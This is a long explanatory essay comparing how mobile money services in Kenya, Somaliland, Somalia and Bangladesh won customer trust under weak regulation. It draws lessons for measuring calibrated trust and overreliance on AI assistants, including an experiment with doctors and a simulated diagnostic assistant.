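# How mobile money earned trust where regulators were weak, and what AI assistants can copy

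## Mobile money and the regulators of its first years

Mobile money is an account that a phone company runs. Customers use a text menu or an app to send money to one another, and they can exchange their balance for cash at a shop. They don't need a bank account or a smartphone. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) counts 2.3 billion registered accounts worldwide in 2025, 593 million of them active in a given month, and more than $2.1 trillion in transactions that year. According to the World Bank's Global Findex survey, mobile money was the only formal account for almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries in 2024.

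The two most relevant early services are M-Pesa and Zaad. Safaricom, Kenya's dominant phone company, launched M-Pesa in March 2007. Telesom launched Zaad in June 2009 in Somaliland, which declared independence from Somalia in 1991 but which most of the world still treats as part of Somalia. Both companies wanted people to exchange banknotes for a balance on a phone at a time when no law fully covered the service. Someone who acts on the advice of an AI assistant (a program built on a language model that answers questions or carries out tasks) in a country where nobody checks such programs is in much the same position as those customers. Anyone who has to deploy or vet an assistant can therefore learn from how the phone companies won trust and how far they deserved it.

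### One payment, step by step

A worker in Nairobi wants to send $25 to her father in another town. That was about the average M-Pesa transfer in a 2008 survey of some 3,000 users. *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and other policymakers, includes the survey result. The prices below come from Mas and Radcliffe's *Mobile Payments go Viral* (2010).

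She has already registered for free, and Safaricom has opened an account tied to her phone number. At a shop near her work, she hands over $26 in Kenyan shillings. The shopkeeper is a shop agent, who takes in and pays out cash for Safaricom and earns a fee each time. He moves $26 of electronic money from his account to hers, and she gets a text message with her new balance. This creates no new money, since he now has $26 less in his account and $26 more in cash.

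She then opens the M-Pesa menu and enters her father's number, the amount and her PIN. The system checks the PIN and the balance, moves $25 to her father's account, deducts a 40-cent fee from hers and sends them both a text message. Her father walks to a shop agent in his own town and reverses the first step, sending the agent electronic money in exchange for banknotes. That costs him 33 cents. He ends up with $24.67 in cash, and the family has paid 73 cents in fees, or about 3% of the transfer.

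This works only if each shop agent has enough electronic money and cash, which together are called his float. He pays for the electronic money in advance, so Safaricom never extends him credit. Each deposit reduces his electronic money and each withdrawal reduces his cash. Agents in cities, where many customers send money, therefore tend to run out of electronic money, while agents in villages, where many customers receive it, tend to run out of cash. Survey respondents in 2008 often complained that agents had no cash left. The electronic money was backed by an equal sum in a pooled trust account at a bank.

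Zaad was free, and until 2015 it dealt only in US dollars. According to Pénicaud and McGrath's *Innovative Inclusion*, customers in the early years deposited and withdrew cash at 178 stores that Telesom owned, and the company recruited no independent shopkeepers. Salaried staff at the stores saw the customer's photograph on a computer screen before handling any money. Roadside agents came later. A 2018 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Mobile money in Somaliland* (2018), describes the typical agent as one person in a shack.

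### What people used before

In Kenya, M-Pesa only had to improve on poor alternatives. In 2006, 58% of people sending money inside the country gave it to a relative or friend to carry, 27% used a bus or matatu (shared taxi) company and 24% bought a post office money order; many used more than one method. Only 11% paid into a bank account, and 19% of Kenyans had one. According to Mas and Radcliffe, the bus companies had no licence to carry money and did not always deliver it, while the post office was slow and expensive and its rural branches ran short of cash.

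Somalilanders had better ways of moving money, but their experiences of storing it had been worse. Since the 1970s, migrants in the Gulf had sent their wages home by hawala. *Following Mobile Money in Somaliland* (Iazzolino, 2015) explains how it works. A client gives cash to an agent in one country, who instructs an agent in another to pay the recipient. The two agents settle up later, often bound by kinship to do so. A recipient with no identity papers answers questions about the sender, and if the answers are wrong, somebody else has to vouch for him.

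When the Somali state collapsed in 1991, the banks collapsed too, and account holders lost their savings. Ten years later the United States froze the assets of al-Barakaat, then the largest Somali remittance company, accusing it of financing terrorism. *Courts, Clans and Companies* (Stremlau and Osman, 2015) reports that the accusation proved unfounded but that many Somalis still lost large sums. Telesom, which started in 2002 with premises and equipment left over from al-Barakaat's telephone business, was therefore not an obvious candidate for people's trust.

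### Kenya: a letter and an audit

Safaricom took its plan to the Central Bank of Kenya in August 2006, and officials first had to decide whether M-Pesa was a bank. The Banking Act defined banking business as taking deposits repayable on demand or after notice, running current accounts with cheques, and lending or investing the money at the deposit-taker's own risk. In January 2007 the central bank's in-house lawyers concluded that M-Pesa did not meet this definition. They argued that customers kept control of their money throughout, that Safaricom could not lend it or use it to fund its business, and that neither Safaricom nor the customers would earn interest on it.

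The argument is much stronger on lending than on deposits. A balance that a customer can exchange for cash at a shop looks very much like money repayable on demand. But the Act joined the three parts of its definition with "and", so on a literal reading a company that never lent the money was not a bank, even if it took deposits.

It was unclear who could regulate M-Pesa if it was not a bank. The central bank had a general duty to oversee payment systems, but nobody had tested whether this duty covered non-banks. A payments bill was still in draft, and officials were content to let the service start and bring it under the new law once Parliament passed it. Safaricom wanted something in writing, so in February 2007 the acting governor issued a short letter of no objection. M-Pesa opened to the public the next month.

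The letter required Safaricom to take "appropriate measures" to protect customers against fraud, loss of money and loss of privacy, and to keep up the quality of the service. Safaricom also had to guard against money laundering, keep records and give them to the authorities when asked, obey existing law in its dealings with shop agents and customers, and send in monthly returns. The conditions, as the Alliance for Financial Inclusion lists them, include no figures or penalties. They had some force because Safaricom sought the central bank's approval before each expansion of the service, such as to salary payments and school fees.

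By November 2008 M-Pesa had 4.5 million active customers, and the banks, which had to follow rules that Safaricom did not, were complaining in public. In December the finance minister, John Michuki, ordered the central bank to audit the service. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he told reporters. The central bank replied in a newspaper notice in January 2009 that customers' money was held in trust at a leading commercial bank, that nobody lent it out, and that officials regularly monitored the system.

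The audit was a soft one, because the central bank was examining a service it had itself allowed and relied on a technical review by Consult Hyperion, the consultancy that had developed the M-Pesa software. The case study that describes these events is not neutral either, since its publisher produced it in close collaboration with the central bank. Still, the inquiry led supervisors to start asking Safaricom for data on complaints. They also began asking how long money stayed in accounts, because 21% of users in the survey said they were storing money there.

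Because the central bank regulated by letter, its decisions also depended heavily on who was applying. Zain, a rival phone company, applied in October 2008 to launch its own service and soon complained that the bank favoured Safaricom. The bank's officials wondered what they would have done with an applicant of less standing. Parliament passed a National Payment System Act in 2011, detailed regulations followed in 2014, and providers now need the central bank's authorisation.

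The closest figure to a head count of Kenya's mobile money users is probably Safaricom's 41 million active M-Pesa users, reported in Citizen Digital's *Safaricom records Ksh.100B in profits as revenue hits Ksh.414B*. Other counts are higher. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Mobile Payments* table lists 91.39 million registered accounts for March 2026, along with 621,389 active shop agents. The country's communications regulator counted 53.4 million subscriptions in the same quarter, according to Kenya News Agency's *Mobile money accounts rise as digital financial services expand*, although Kenya has only a little over 52 million people, children included. Neither number is a head count because one person can hold several accounts, as Techweez (2026) points out.

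### Somaliland: almost nobody to ask

Somaliland's central bank started work in 1994, but parliament did not ratify its legal status until April 2012, almost three years after Zaad's launch. In 2009 the territory had no rules on electronic money. Telesom obtained a remittance licence, but the remittance rules did not specifically cover mobile money. Iazzolino reports that, in place of regulation, Telesom's chief executive and the central bank's governor at the time agreed informally that Telesom would help write the rules for its own service.

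In the meantime Telesom wrote its own rules. It capped ordinary accounts at $2,000 and asked for an identity document or, since many Somalilanders had none, written confirmation of identity from a local chief or a well-known businessperson. Because it hoped to expand abroad, it modelled these checks on the guidelines of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. So Telesom was under some outside pressure to check who its customers were, but much less to make sure it could pay them back.

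In 2021 a mobile money regulation was still in its final draft, with temporary guidelines in its place, according to *Regulatory environment analysis* (2021), a study for GSMA, the phone operators' trade association. The study found that authorities in all the Somali territories issued and renewed licences but did very little to regulate the companies after that. Telesom's website now describes Zaad as licensed by the central bank.

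The central bank struggled to enforce a ban on small mobile money transfers. In 2018 the government barred transfers of less than $100, to push small payments back into Somaliland shillings and restrain inflation. *Central Bank Asks Mobile Money Operators to Comply with Monetary Policies* (Somaliland Chronicle, 2020) reports that by December 2020 one provider had never applied the rule, customers of the others had found a simple way round it, and the central bank was asking the companies to comply by the following February. Goth (2025) reports that in September 2025 the central bank ordered a new suspension of transfers under $100. The rule concerned the currency, and compliance with it would not show whether customers' dollars were safe.

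Somaliland is gaining formal financial institutions. The central bank launched a national payment system in March 2026, which Abdiasis (2026) welcomes as a cure for wallets and banks that do not connect. The territory now has six licensed commercial banks, according to tech.africa's *Q&A* (2026), which describes Zaad and its rival eDahab as services that almost everyone uses. Precise usage figures are older. *War, Peace and the Circulation of Mobile Money Across the Somali Territories* (Iazzolino and Stremlau, 2023) gives 700,000 active Zaad users in 2019. It also gives an estimate of 78% of the population, which must count something else, since Somaliland already had about 3.85 million people in 2010. Active Zaad customers used the service especially heavily, making over 30 transactions a month in the early 2010s, when the world average was 8.5.

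### Somalia: the rules arrive twelve years late

Hormuud, Telesom's sister company in southern Somalia, began its own mobile money service in 2009. The Central Bank of Somalia gave it the country's first mobile money licence on 27 February 2021. The Deccan Herald reported that about 3 million people were using the service by then.

On paper, Somalia's current rules are stricter than anything Safaricom faced in 2007. The Central Bank of Somalia requires $2 million in capital and a bank account for customers' funds, and a licence lasts two years, according to its *Mobile Money Services* page. An applicant may list the rules it does not yet meet, with a plan to meet them within two years. An earlier version of the regulation had a large gap, because it did not require providers to hold liquid assets equal to what they owed customers. The 2021 amended version requires providers to back customers'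 balances in full and keep customers' money separate from their own, according to RegAlert's summary in *Mobile Money Regulations 2020 (Amended 2021)* (2025).

Enforcement is difficult because Somalia's federal government has little reach in much of the south. Iazzolino and Stremlau describe phone companies paying the militant group al-Shabaab for permission to operate in the areas it holds, where bank inspectors seem unlikely to go.

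### Did weak rules help or hurt?

Stremlau and Osman suggest that mobile money did well in Somaliland partly because the government kept out of it. They compare it with India and Nigeria, where banks had a large say in stricter rules and the services were slow to take off. Iazzolino and Stremlau later went further, writing that mobile money across the Somali territories may have thrived because there was no legal framework. Mas and Radcliffe, looking at Kenya, give the regulator more credit. They argue that regulation can help secure trust in a new scheme but can also stifle it. In their account, the Central Bank of Kenya struck a workable balance by requiring that customers' money sit in regulated banks and reviewing the technology, while otherwise letting Safaricom design the service as it saw fit.

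Both sides agree that heavy early rules would have slowed mobile money down, but they disagree about whether a light regulator is any better than none. The evidence on this is thin because India and Nigeria differ from Somaliland in many ways besides their rules, and Kenya had one phone company with most of the market, which would have helped M-Pesa under almost any regulator.

It is also hard to credit Kenya's central bank with securing the public's trust. The ministers' attendance at the launch must have helped somewhat, but the legal opinion was not public, and the central bank did not explain its case to the country until January 2009, when millions had already signed up. Its effect on the service's safety is much easier to see than its effect on whether people thought the service was safe.

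Account balances don't settle whether regulators made customers confident, either. If a regulator makes people confident, they should leave more money in their accounts, yet a government audit in August 2009 found an average of $2.70 in an M-Pesa account. Zaad's customers had effectively no regulator and used their accounts as everyday wallets, but they had reasons unrelated to confidence, such as salaries that arrived by phone and a wish to hold dollars. Some also limited how much they kept in their accounts. One man told Stremlau and Osman that he withdrew his money whenever it reached $500, because he could think of nobody to sue if it disappeared.

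Kenya's central bank regulated Safaricom lightly, but it did have some control. It could have refused the letter, it saw monthly figures, and it made sure that a bank held the customers' money. Its oversight may therefore partly explain the trust that Safaricom's own actions seem to have earned. That makes Somaliland a harder test, and a closer match for an AI assistant that nobody effectively oversees. Even Telesom faced some outside checks, since it had a strong rival in the remittance company Dahabshiil, and customers with a grievance could turn to clan elders or, with less hope, to the courts.

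## Measuring whether trust is deserved

Millions of people exchanged cash for a balance on a phone, but that alone doesn't show they were right to do so. To judge whether they were, we need to distinguish what people expect of a service from how they use it, how reliable it is and how much they like it.

Trust is the expectation that something will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. This definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, and researchers who study AI assistants still mostly use it. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving money in an account or acting on an answer. Trustworthiness is how reliably the service does its job, whatever anyone expects. It has to be measured separately, for example by having an inspector pose as a customer at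 a mobile money agent's counter, or by asking an assistant questions with known answers. Satisfaction is how pleased people are with the service, which may depend as much on price and convenience as on reliability.

Trust is only one reason people rely on something. Lee and See point out that operators who trust a machine may leave it off because they have no time to switch it on. People also rely on things they distrust when they have nothing better, as many Kenyans presumably did with the bus companies that carried money before M-Pesa.

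### What M-Pesa's users said and did

Mas and Radcliffe report that 98% of M-Pesa users in the 2008 survey were happy with the service. That figure is less striking in the tables published later in *Mobile Money* by Jack and Suri (2011), the economists who ran the survey. Users rated their happiness from 1 to 10. About 55% gave a 10, and the total reaches 98% only when every rating from 6 upwards is counted.

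The same users were much less sure of the shop agents. Only 65% said they trusted their nearest agent, and 16% had been unable to withdraw cash from that agent. Users could evidently be happy with M-Pesa but wary of its agents, and a single question about "trust in M-Pesa" would not have shown this difference.

In 2009, Jack and Suri re-interviewed about 2,000 of the 3,000 households. The share of users giving a 10 had fallen to 35%, while the share who said that losing M-Pesa would hurt them badly had risen from 85% to 91%. Users had become more dependent on M-Pesa and less satisfied with it, or perhaps they just expected more. The large rise in trust in shop agents, to 95%, may be due to a change in the question. Interviewers now asked about the agents in the customer's last two transactions, and people tend to use shops they trust.

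Reliance is just as hard to measure. Reportedly, 21% of users stored money in their accounts, but Jack and Suri's tables show 76% of user households saving on M-Pesa. The difference seems to be largely because Jack and Suri counted any money held for more than 24 hours by anyone in the household. In a separate national survey in 2009, 26% of users said they saved.

The accounts held little money, though probably more than the average of $2.70 that Mas and Radcliffe took from the government audit of January 2009. The audit gave a figure of 203 shillings per customer for August 2008 ($2.70 at Mas and Radcliffe's exchange rate), but described it as deposits minus withdrawals rather than a balance. Mbiti and Weil (2016) explain in *Mobile Banking* that they also first read the figure as a balance but no longer do. They took monthly totals for the trust accounts that held customers' money, subtracted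 an estimate of the shop agents' share, and got about 700 shillings per customer, or roughly $10. Most accounts were presumably close to empty at any one time, with a few people holding much more.

Kenyans' small M-Pesa balances don't prove that they trusted the service to send money but not to keep it. M-Pesa paid no interest in a year of 15% inflation, and there was usually somewhere nearby to withdraw cash. But withdrawing quickly was expensive, as a calculation by Mbiti and Weil shows. Someone who receives 1,000 shillings a month pays 25 shillings to withdraw it, and would pay the same 25 shillings to withdraw 2,000 every second month. Waiting therefore saves 25 shillings in return for leaving 975 in the account for a month, a return of 2.6% a month or about 36% a year. Many customers seem to have passed up returns like this. Distrust or an urgent need for the money could explain why,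 but Mbiti and Weil suspect that people keep small balances to avoid requests from relatives and the temptation to spend.

Some customers did leave money in their accounts for weeks. By early 2010, the average shilling in the system changed hands about four times a month. If everyone had deposited, sent and withdrawn within a day, it would have changed hands more than thirty times. But a mix of thirty people whose money passes through in a day and nine who hold the same sum for a month could also produce a figure of about four, so the average doesn't show who kept money in their accounts or why. Central bank officials looked for idle money instead. According to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, they found that 60,000 of 4 million accounts had not been touched for 30 days and held an average of 1,468 shillings each, or about $20.

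### Calibrated trust and overtrust

To judge whether M-Pesa deserved trust, one has to compare how much people trusted it with how reliable it was. Even a perfect measure of trust alone would not be enough. Lee and See call the match between trust and reliability calibration. Overtrust exceeds what a system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew believed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automatic controllers that could have helped them.

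Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in ability. Suppose an assistant is excellent at arithmetic, fair on land law and poor on drug doses. If a user trusts it about equally on all three, that trust has poor resolution, even if it is right on average.

It is hard to compare what people expect of an assistant directly with its percentage of correct answers, so researchers usually look at which answers people accept. They measure the share of wrong answers that users accept and the share of right answers that they reject. If an assistant is right on 80 questions out of 100, the first share is calculated from the 20 wrong answers and the second from the 80 right ones.

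| User | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 80 right, 20 wrong |
| Accepts nothing | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | none |
| Discriminates | 5 of 20 (25%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 72 right, 5 wrong |

Another user has heard that the assistant is right 80% of the time, so they accept 80 of its 100 answers at random. Their trust matches the assistant's record exactly, but on average they accept 16 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 16 of the 80 right ones. Knowing the overall accuracy has not helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

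The discriminating user accepts 90% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. For everybody else in the example, the gap is zero. This gap can be used to test anything a provider does to win trust. A change that widens the gap makes trust follow reliability, whereas one that makes people accept more right and wrong answers alike raises trust regardless of reliability. The same test works between providers, by comparing how readily people accept answers from a good assistant and from a bad one. A provider can also make its service more reliable, which reduces harm even to people who trust it blindly.

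The value of discriminating between right and wrong answers depends on how much harm the wrong ones do. Suppose a right answer that the user acts on is worth 1, and a wrong one does *L* of harm. Accepting everything then yields 80 − 20*L*, discriminating yields 72 − 5*L*, and ignoring the assistant yields 0. Discriminating beats accepting everything once *L* is above about 0.53, so it helps even when mistakes do fairly little harm. It beats ignoring the assistant only while *L* is below 14.4. If a wrong dose does twenty times as much harm as a right one does good, even this careful user would do better to ignore the assistant.

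### How soon a failure shows

People learn which answers to trust mainly by finding out which ones were wrong. This is much easier for some services than for others. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear in use. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards without great expense. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels much the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

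M-Pesa had something of all three. Customers could read the fees on a poster before paying. They could check a deposit by waiting at the counter about a minute for the text message, so they could catch a missing deposit while the shop agent was still there. But they had no practical way to check that a bank held money equal to all the balances, and they might have discovered a shortfall only if too many people had asked for cash at once. Mas and Radcliffe similarly write that customers can test payments in real time, while savings require trust over a longer period. The happy users of 2008 therefore had good evidence that transfers arrived, but hardly any that their money was safe.

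An AI assistant can cover the same range in a single conversation. A broken spreadsheet formula fails immediately, and wrong directions to a clinic become obvious within the hour. A legal citation is easy to check, but someone has to do it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Bad medical advice may never be detected, because many patients recover despite it and others get worse after good advice. Someone vetting an assistant can therefore learn quite a lot from user ratings about its formulas and directions, but very little about its diagnoses.

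It is also hard to know how far to trust a program that will answer almost anything. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to predict how a language model would do in one area from its successes and failures in another. A clinic manager who has seen an assistant write fifty good letters has learned little about how reliable it is on drug interactions, but may well trust it more on that subject too. Phone companies benefited from a similar effect, since a customer who had watched fifty transfers arrive was probably more willing to leave money in the account.

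### Doctors and an assistant they trusted

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement of both errors. Twenty doctors recruited online each diagnosed 30 invented patients. For each patient, the doctor chose one of four diagnoses, saw the assistant's choice and a confidence percentage, and then chose again. After learning the correct diagnosis, the doctor rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant was a simulation set to be right about 71% of the time. Doctors working alone were right 74% of the time, so they had no reason to defer to it routinely.

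Srinivasan and Thomason counted only cases in which the doctor's first choice differed from the assistant's. When trust was high, doctors switched to 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust made doctors reject fewer right diagnoses but accept more wrong ones, as one would expect if it made them more open to the assistant's advice in general rather than better at judging it.

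The pattern was similar among 60 lay people who answered school science questions. Across the three experiments, the correlation between trust and switching to the assistant's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations use averages for each level of trust, so the link is bound to be weaker for individual decisions.

The doctors' figures have some weaknesses. They probably rest on fewer than 200 wrong diagnoses. Nobody assigned trust at random, so the more trusting doctors may have been less confident or less skilled, and would have accepted more bad advice anyway. The doctors also learned the right answer after every case, which turned diagnosis from a credence good into an experience good. Doctors in a real clinic seldom get such quick correction, and patients even less often.

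Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to reduce both errors. When a user's trust fell below 5, the assistant gave reasons for its answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. When trust was low or high in this sense, the sum of the two error rates fell by 9% to 38%, and users' final answers became 8% to 20% more accurate. Giving supporting reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. In a separate test on the science questions, a forced ten-second pause helped users whose trust was high, but showing a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help those whose trust was low. The approach also helped when a real language model replaced the simulation.

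So pushing against the user's current leaning worked. A provider paid per question might not want to do that, because it means casting doubt on its product when customers like it most.

### What surveys, experiments and logs can show

*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people overtrust AI by default, citing experiments on grave decisions. The doctors don't fit this claim very well. Even when their trust wasn't low, they rejected 40% of the correct diagnoses that contradicted their own. But they had committed to an answer before they saw the assistant's, and people often stick to what they have already said. Most users outside a laboratory ask an assistant because they don't have an answer yet, so an experiment of this kind could easily understate how often they accept a wrong one.

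Ibrahim and colleagues describe the main ways of measuring reliance. The simplest is to count how often people accept advice, but this includes answers that they would have reached on their own. Counting how often they switch from a first answer, as Srinivasan and Thomason did, avoids the problem. For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

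weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A farmer plans to use 40 kg of fertiliser, an assistant recommends 60 kg, and the farmer settles on 55 kg. The farmer has moved 15 kg of the 20 kg difference, which gives the advice a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on whether 60 kg was right, which the formula doesn't measure.

All these methods suit short answers that are either right or wrong. As of 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues knew of only a few studies of reliance on language models specifically, and those asked people to judge whether factual statements were true. Assistants' everyday replies are longer and often only partly right, and questions about a career or a marriage may have no correct answer. So nobody can give a single rate of overreliance for today's assistants, and a rate measured on one task is of little use for predicting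 the rate on another.

Surveys are cheap and can ask people directly about trust, but people often misreport their own behaviour. CGAP's *How Do Kenyans Really Use M-PESA?* compares what more than 400 low-income users in Nairobi said with their transaction records. Users with average balances under 500 shillings overestimated them by 41%, while those with larger balances underestimated theirs by 59%. Many may have just named a sum that sounded normal. About 41% of users had trouble depositing or withdrawing cash at least twice a month, but they didn't regard this as much of a problem, and 86% simply went to another shop agent. A satisfaction survey could miss failures that people have learned to work around.

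Logs avoid the problem of memory, but they record actions without the reasons for them. M-Pesa's records could show a balance of 700 shillings, but not whether its owner was cautious, poor or about to pay the rent. An assistant's logs show what people asked, what it replied and whether they came back. They rarely show whether anyone acted on a reply, and they don't show whether it was right unless somebody checks. People may also come back because the assistant is quick rather than because they trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways to infer users' trust from their answers and other behaviour in the experiment, but none was accurate enough to identify when trust was very high or very low, so they had to ask users directly.

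Someone deploying an assistant where nobody oversees it can still run a small test with local users and questions whose answers a local expert has checked, but getting enough wrong answers is hard. In the example above, the discriminating user accepted 5 of 20 wrong answers, or 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%. Estimating it to within about 6 points takes about 200 wrong answers. An assistant that is right 80% of the time produces that many in 1,000 questions, but one that is right 98% of the time takes 10,000. Overtrust therefore gets harder to measure as assistants improve, and users get less practice at catching mistakes. Testers can address both problems by planting wrong answers, as in Srinivasan and Thomason's simulation, and telling users afterwards which ones they were.

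## Making the promise to pay credible

Mobile money customers had to rely on whatever backed the balance on their phones. In Kenya this was a bank account that Safaricom could not spend from, and in Somaliland it was mainly Telesom's wish to stay in business. Testers can plant wrong answers in an AI assistant to see whether users catch them, but these customers had no comparable way to test whether their money was still there.

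### Kenya's trust account

M-Pesa's designers intended electronic money to exist only if someone had paid ordinary money into the trust account. A shop agent who paid in 10,000 shillings received 10,000 in electronic money. His later transactions with customers only moved that money between phones, so the total stayed equal to the balance in the trust account.

Trustees oversaw the instructions to the bank, and every withdrawal from the account needed authorisation, according to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion. Safaricom could not lend or spend the customers' money, and it checked the shop agents' float against the day's transactions. By early 2010, Mas and Radcliffe report, the money was in two regulated banks and the interest went to a not-for-profit trust. Giving up the interest removed one reason for Safaricom to choose a shaky bank that paid more. But Safaricom controlled the trust,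 and nobody had yet decided what it was for.

The arrangement protected customers' money well against being spent by Safaricom, and it should have kept the money from the company's creditors if Safaricom had gone bankrupt. It offered less protection if a bank failed. Deposit insurance usually pays up to a limit for each account holder, which is little help to millions of people who share one account, unless the insurer counts each of them separately. The trust account also depended on honest electronic records. If an insider had credited customers with money that nobody had paid in, the trust account would not have held enough to cover their balances, even with every real deposit intact.

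M-Pesa already had millions of users in December 2008, when Safaricom's chief executive, Michael Joseph, told the *Daily Nation* that customers' money was in a trust account that no employee could access. Some customers may have heard about the account earlier, but it probably did more to make M-Pesa safe than to convince people that it was. It protected customers who had never heard of it, as well as those who trusted Safaricom for bad reasons.

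### Somaliland: a signature but no guarantee

The man who withdrew his money from Zaad whenever it reached $500 told Stremlau and Osman in 2014 that the company had shown him no letter of guarantee when he opened his account, though it had him sign documents about who would inherit the money if he died. He was happy to send money through Zaad but did not trust it with his savings.

Other customers left much more in their accounts. Iazzolino reports that in early 2014 about 59% of Zaad's customers kept money there, with an average balance of $37, compared with 83% of retailers, whose average was $352. Some livestock traders held as much as $100,000. A jeweller in Hargeysa, the capital, withdrew money whenever his balance reached $2,000, leaving about $500 in the account. Most of the people Stremlau and Osman interviewed had experienced few problems with the service, and some believed that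 Telesom would restore their money even if something happened to the network.

As far as anyone outside the company could tell, no separate custodian backed this belief. The central bank's governor told Iazzolino that Telesom was "outside our reach" and that the bank did not know how much money the company made. An undated opinion piece, Mobile Money Africa's *Somaliland*, alleges that Zaad mixed customers' money with its own working capital. It gives no evidence, but nobody seems to have published evidence to the contrary, and that uncertainty alone was bad for customers.

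Somalilanders who worried about their balances often brought up al-Barakaat, a remittance company. In November 2001 the United States froze its American assets, and thousands of customers lost access to their money. Its phone service soon lost the American gateway that carried its international calls. The company went bankrupt, and its telephone network, the leading one in southern Somalia, collapsed.

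Al-Barakaat's customers lost their money because a foreign government acted on an unfounded accusation, not because the company cheated them, and its good reputation could not protect them. A separate custodian might have helped, depending on where it kept the money and in whose name. The man with the $500 limit had a defence against dishonesty, bankruptcy and foreign governments, though it meant carrying cash.

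### Balances with nothing behind them

Bangladesh required trust accounts, but some mobile money balances there still appear to have been unbacked. The country's postal service launched Nagad, a mobile money service, in March 2019, and a private company then called Third Wave Technologies ran it. The central bank later said that Nagad had issued 6.45 billion taka (a little over $50 million) more in electronic money than it held in funds. According to The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, the central bank also said that the trust accounts were not in the post office's name or under its control, although the conditions for the service required both.

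The Business Standard's *Nagad spells trouble for post office, customers* reports that Third Wave had already borrowed 5 billion taka from a bank in February 2021, using the customers' trust fund as collateral. The money stayed in the account, but the bank now had a claim on it. Prothom Alo's *Digital fraudulence* puts the total discrepancies much higher, at 23.56 billion taka. It adds that the central bank did not monitor Nagad and repeatedly extended its temporary approval.

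Nagad's former chief executive told The Daily Star that the case rested on false and fabricated claims. The company had also said in a press release, AAP's *Audit finds no irregularities in Nagad*, that it expected the central bank to clear it. A customer reading the press release couldn't have told whether the allegations or the company's account was true. The alleged excess comes to roughly 72 taka, or about 60 US cents, for each of Nagad's approximately 90 million subscribers, and none of them would have seen anything wrong on their own phone.

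Kenya and Bangladesh both had "trust accounts", but they differed in who could give the bank instructions. Bangladesh's central bank also seems to have concluded that this difference matters. Its 2025 draft rules, seen by The Daily Star, would require each issuer of electronic money to set up a separate trust entity to hold the accounts.

In Uganda, staff at the phone company MTN made fictitious entries in its mobile money system between May and December 2011 and took the money out through one of the company's shops, according to Daily Monitor's *Court orders ex MTN staff to refund Shs5b*. The judgment, published by ULII, an online library of Ugandan law, lists embezzlement counts of 3.759 billion and 5.846 billion shillings, or 9.6 billion in all. CGAP's *Fraud in Uganda* puts the loss at about $3.4 million and says six former employees were charged with defrauding the company. Since prosecutors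 treated MTN as the victim, customers presumably kept their balances. A smaller company might not have been able to absorb the loss.

### Reputation as a bond

Telesom had no trustees and little to fear from a regulator, but it could still lose its customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this threat is enough to keep a company honest. They assumed that no court would enforce any promise and that managers cared only about money. Such a company will keep its promises as long as the present value of the future profit it would lose by cheating is greater than what it would gain.

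Klein and Leffler's main result is that a good name keeps a company honest only if customers pay somewhat more than cost. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, an honest company earns no profit worth protecting, so it will cheat even if every customer hears about it the next day. The extra that customers pay serves as a bond that the company forfeits if it cheats. Klein and Leffler trace the idea back to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because people trusted them with precious metals. In their model, with an interest rate of 5% a year, honesty is more profitable as long as a year of cheating would bring in less than 21 times a year's honest profit.

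For mobile money, the condition can be written as

*B* < *mR* ÷ *d*

where *B* is the money the company could take, *R* its monthly revenue, *m* the share of revenue that is profit, and *d* the monthly discount rate. The right-hand side is the value today of the same profit every month for ever.

In January 2010 M-Pesa had 9 million customers, who held an average of $2.70 each, or about $24 million in total. Mas and Radcliffe put its revenue at $7 million a month. Its profit margin is harder to find, and GSMA (2012) had to extrapolate costs from Safaricom's operating statistics. If the margin was 20%, M-Pesa earned $1.4 million a month. At a discount rate of 2% a month, or about 27% a year, its future profits were worth $1.4 million ÷ 0.02, or $70 million. Both the margin and the discount rate are guesses, and the discount rate is deliberately high. On these assumptions, if there had been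 no trust account and Safaricom had taken its customers' $24 million, it would have given up $70 million in future profits.

The figure of $2.70 per customer is probably too low. Mbiti and Weil's estimate of roughly $10 makes the total about $90 million. M-Pesa's own profits were not a large enough bond for that amount, but Safaricom also had its phone business to lose. M-Pesa brought in only 8% of Safaricom's revenue, so the whole company took in about $87.5 million a month. At the same margin and discount rate, Safaricom's future profits were worth $875 million. A theft from M-Pesa would have cost the company more than it gained if it had also driven away even 2.5% of the profits from the rest of the business.

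| Assumption | Money held | Future profit at stake | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.70 per customer, M-Pesa's profits only | $24 million | $70 million | Yes |
| $10 per customer, M-Pesa's profits only | $90 million | $70 million | No |
| $10 per customer, all of Safaricom's profits | $90 million | $875 million | Yes |
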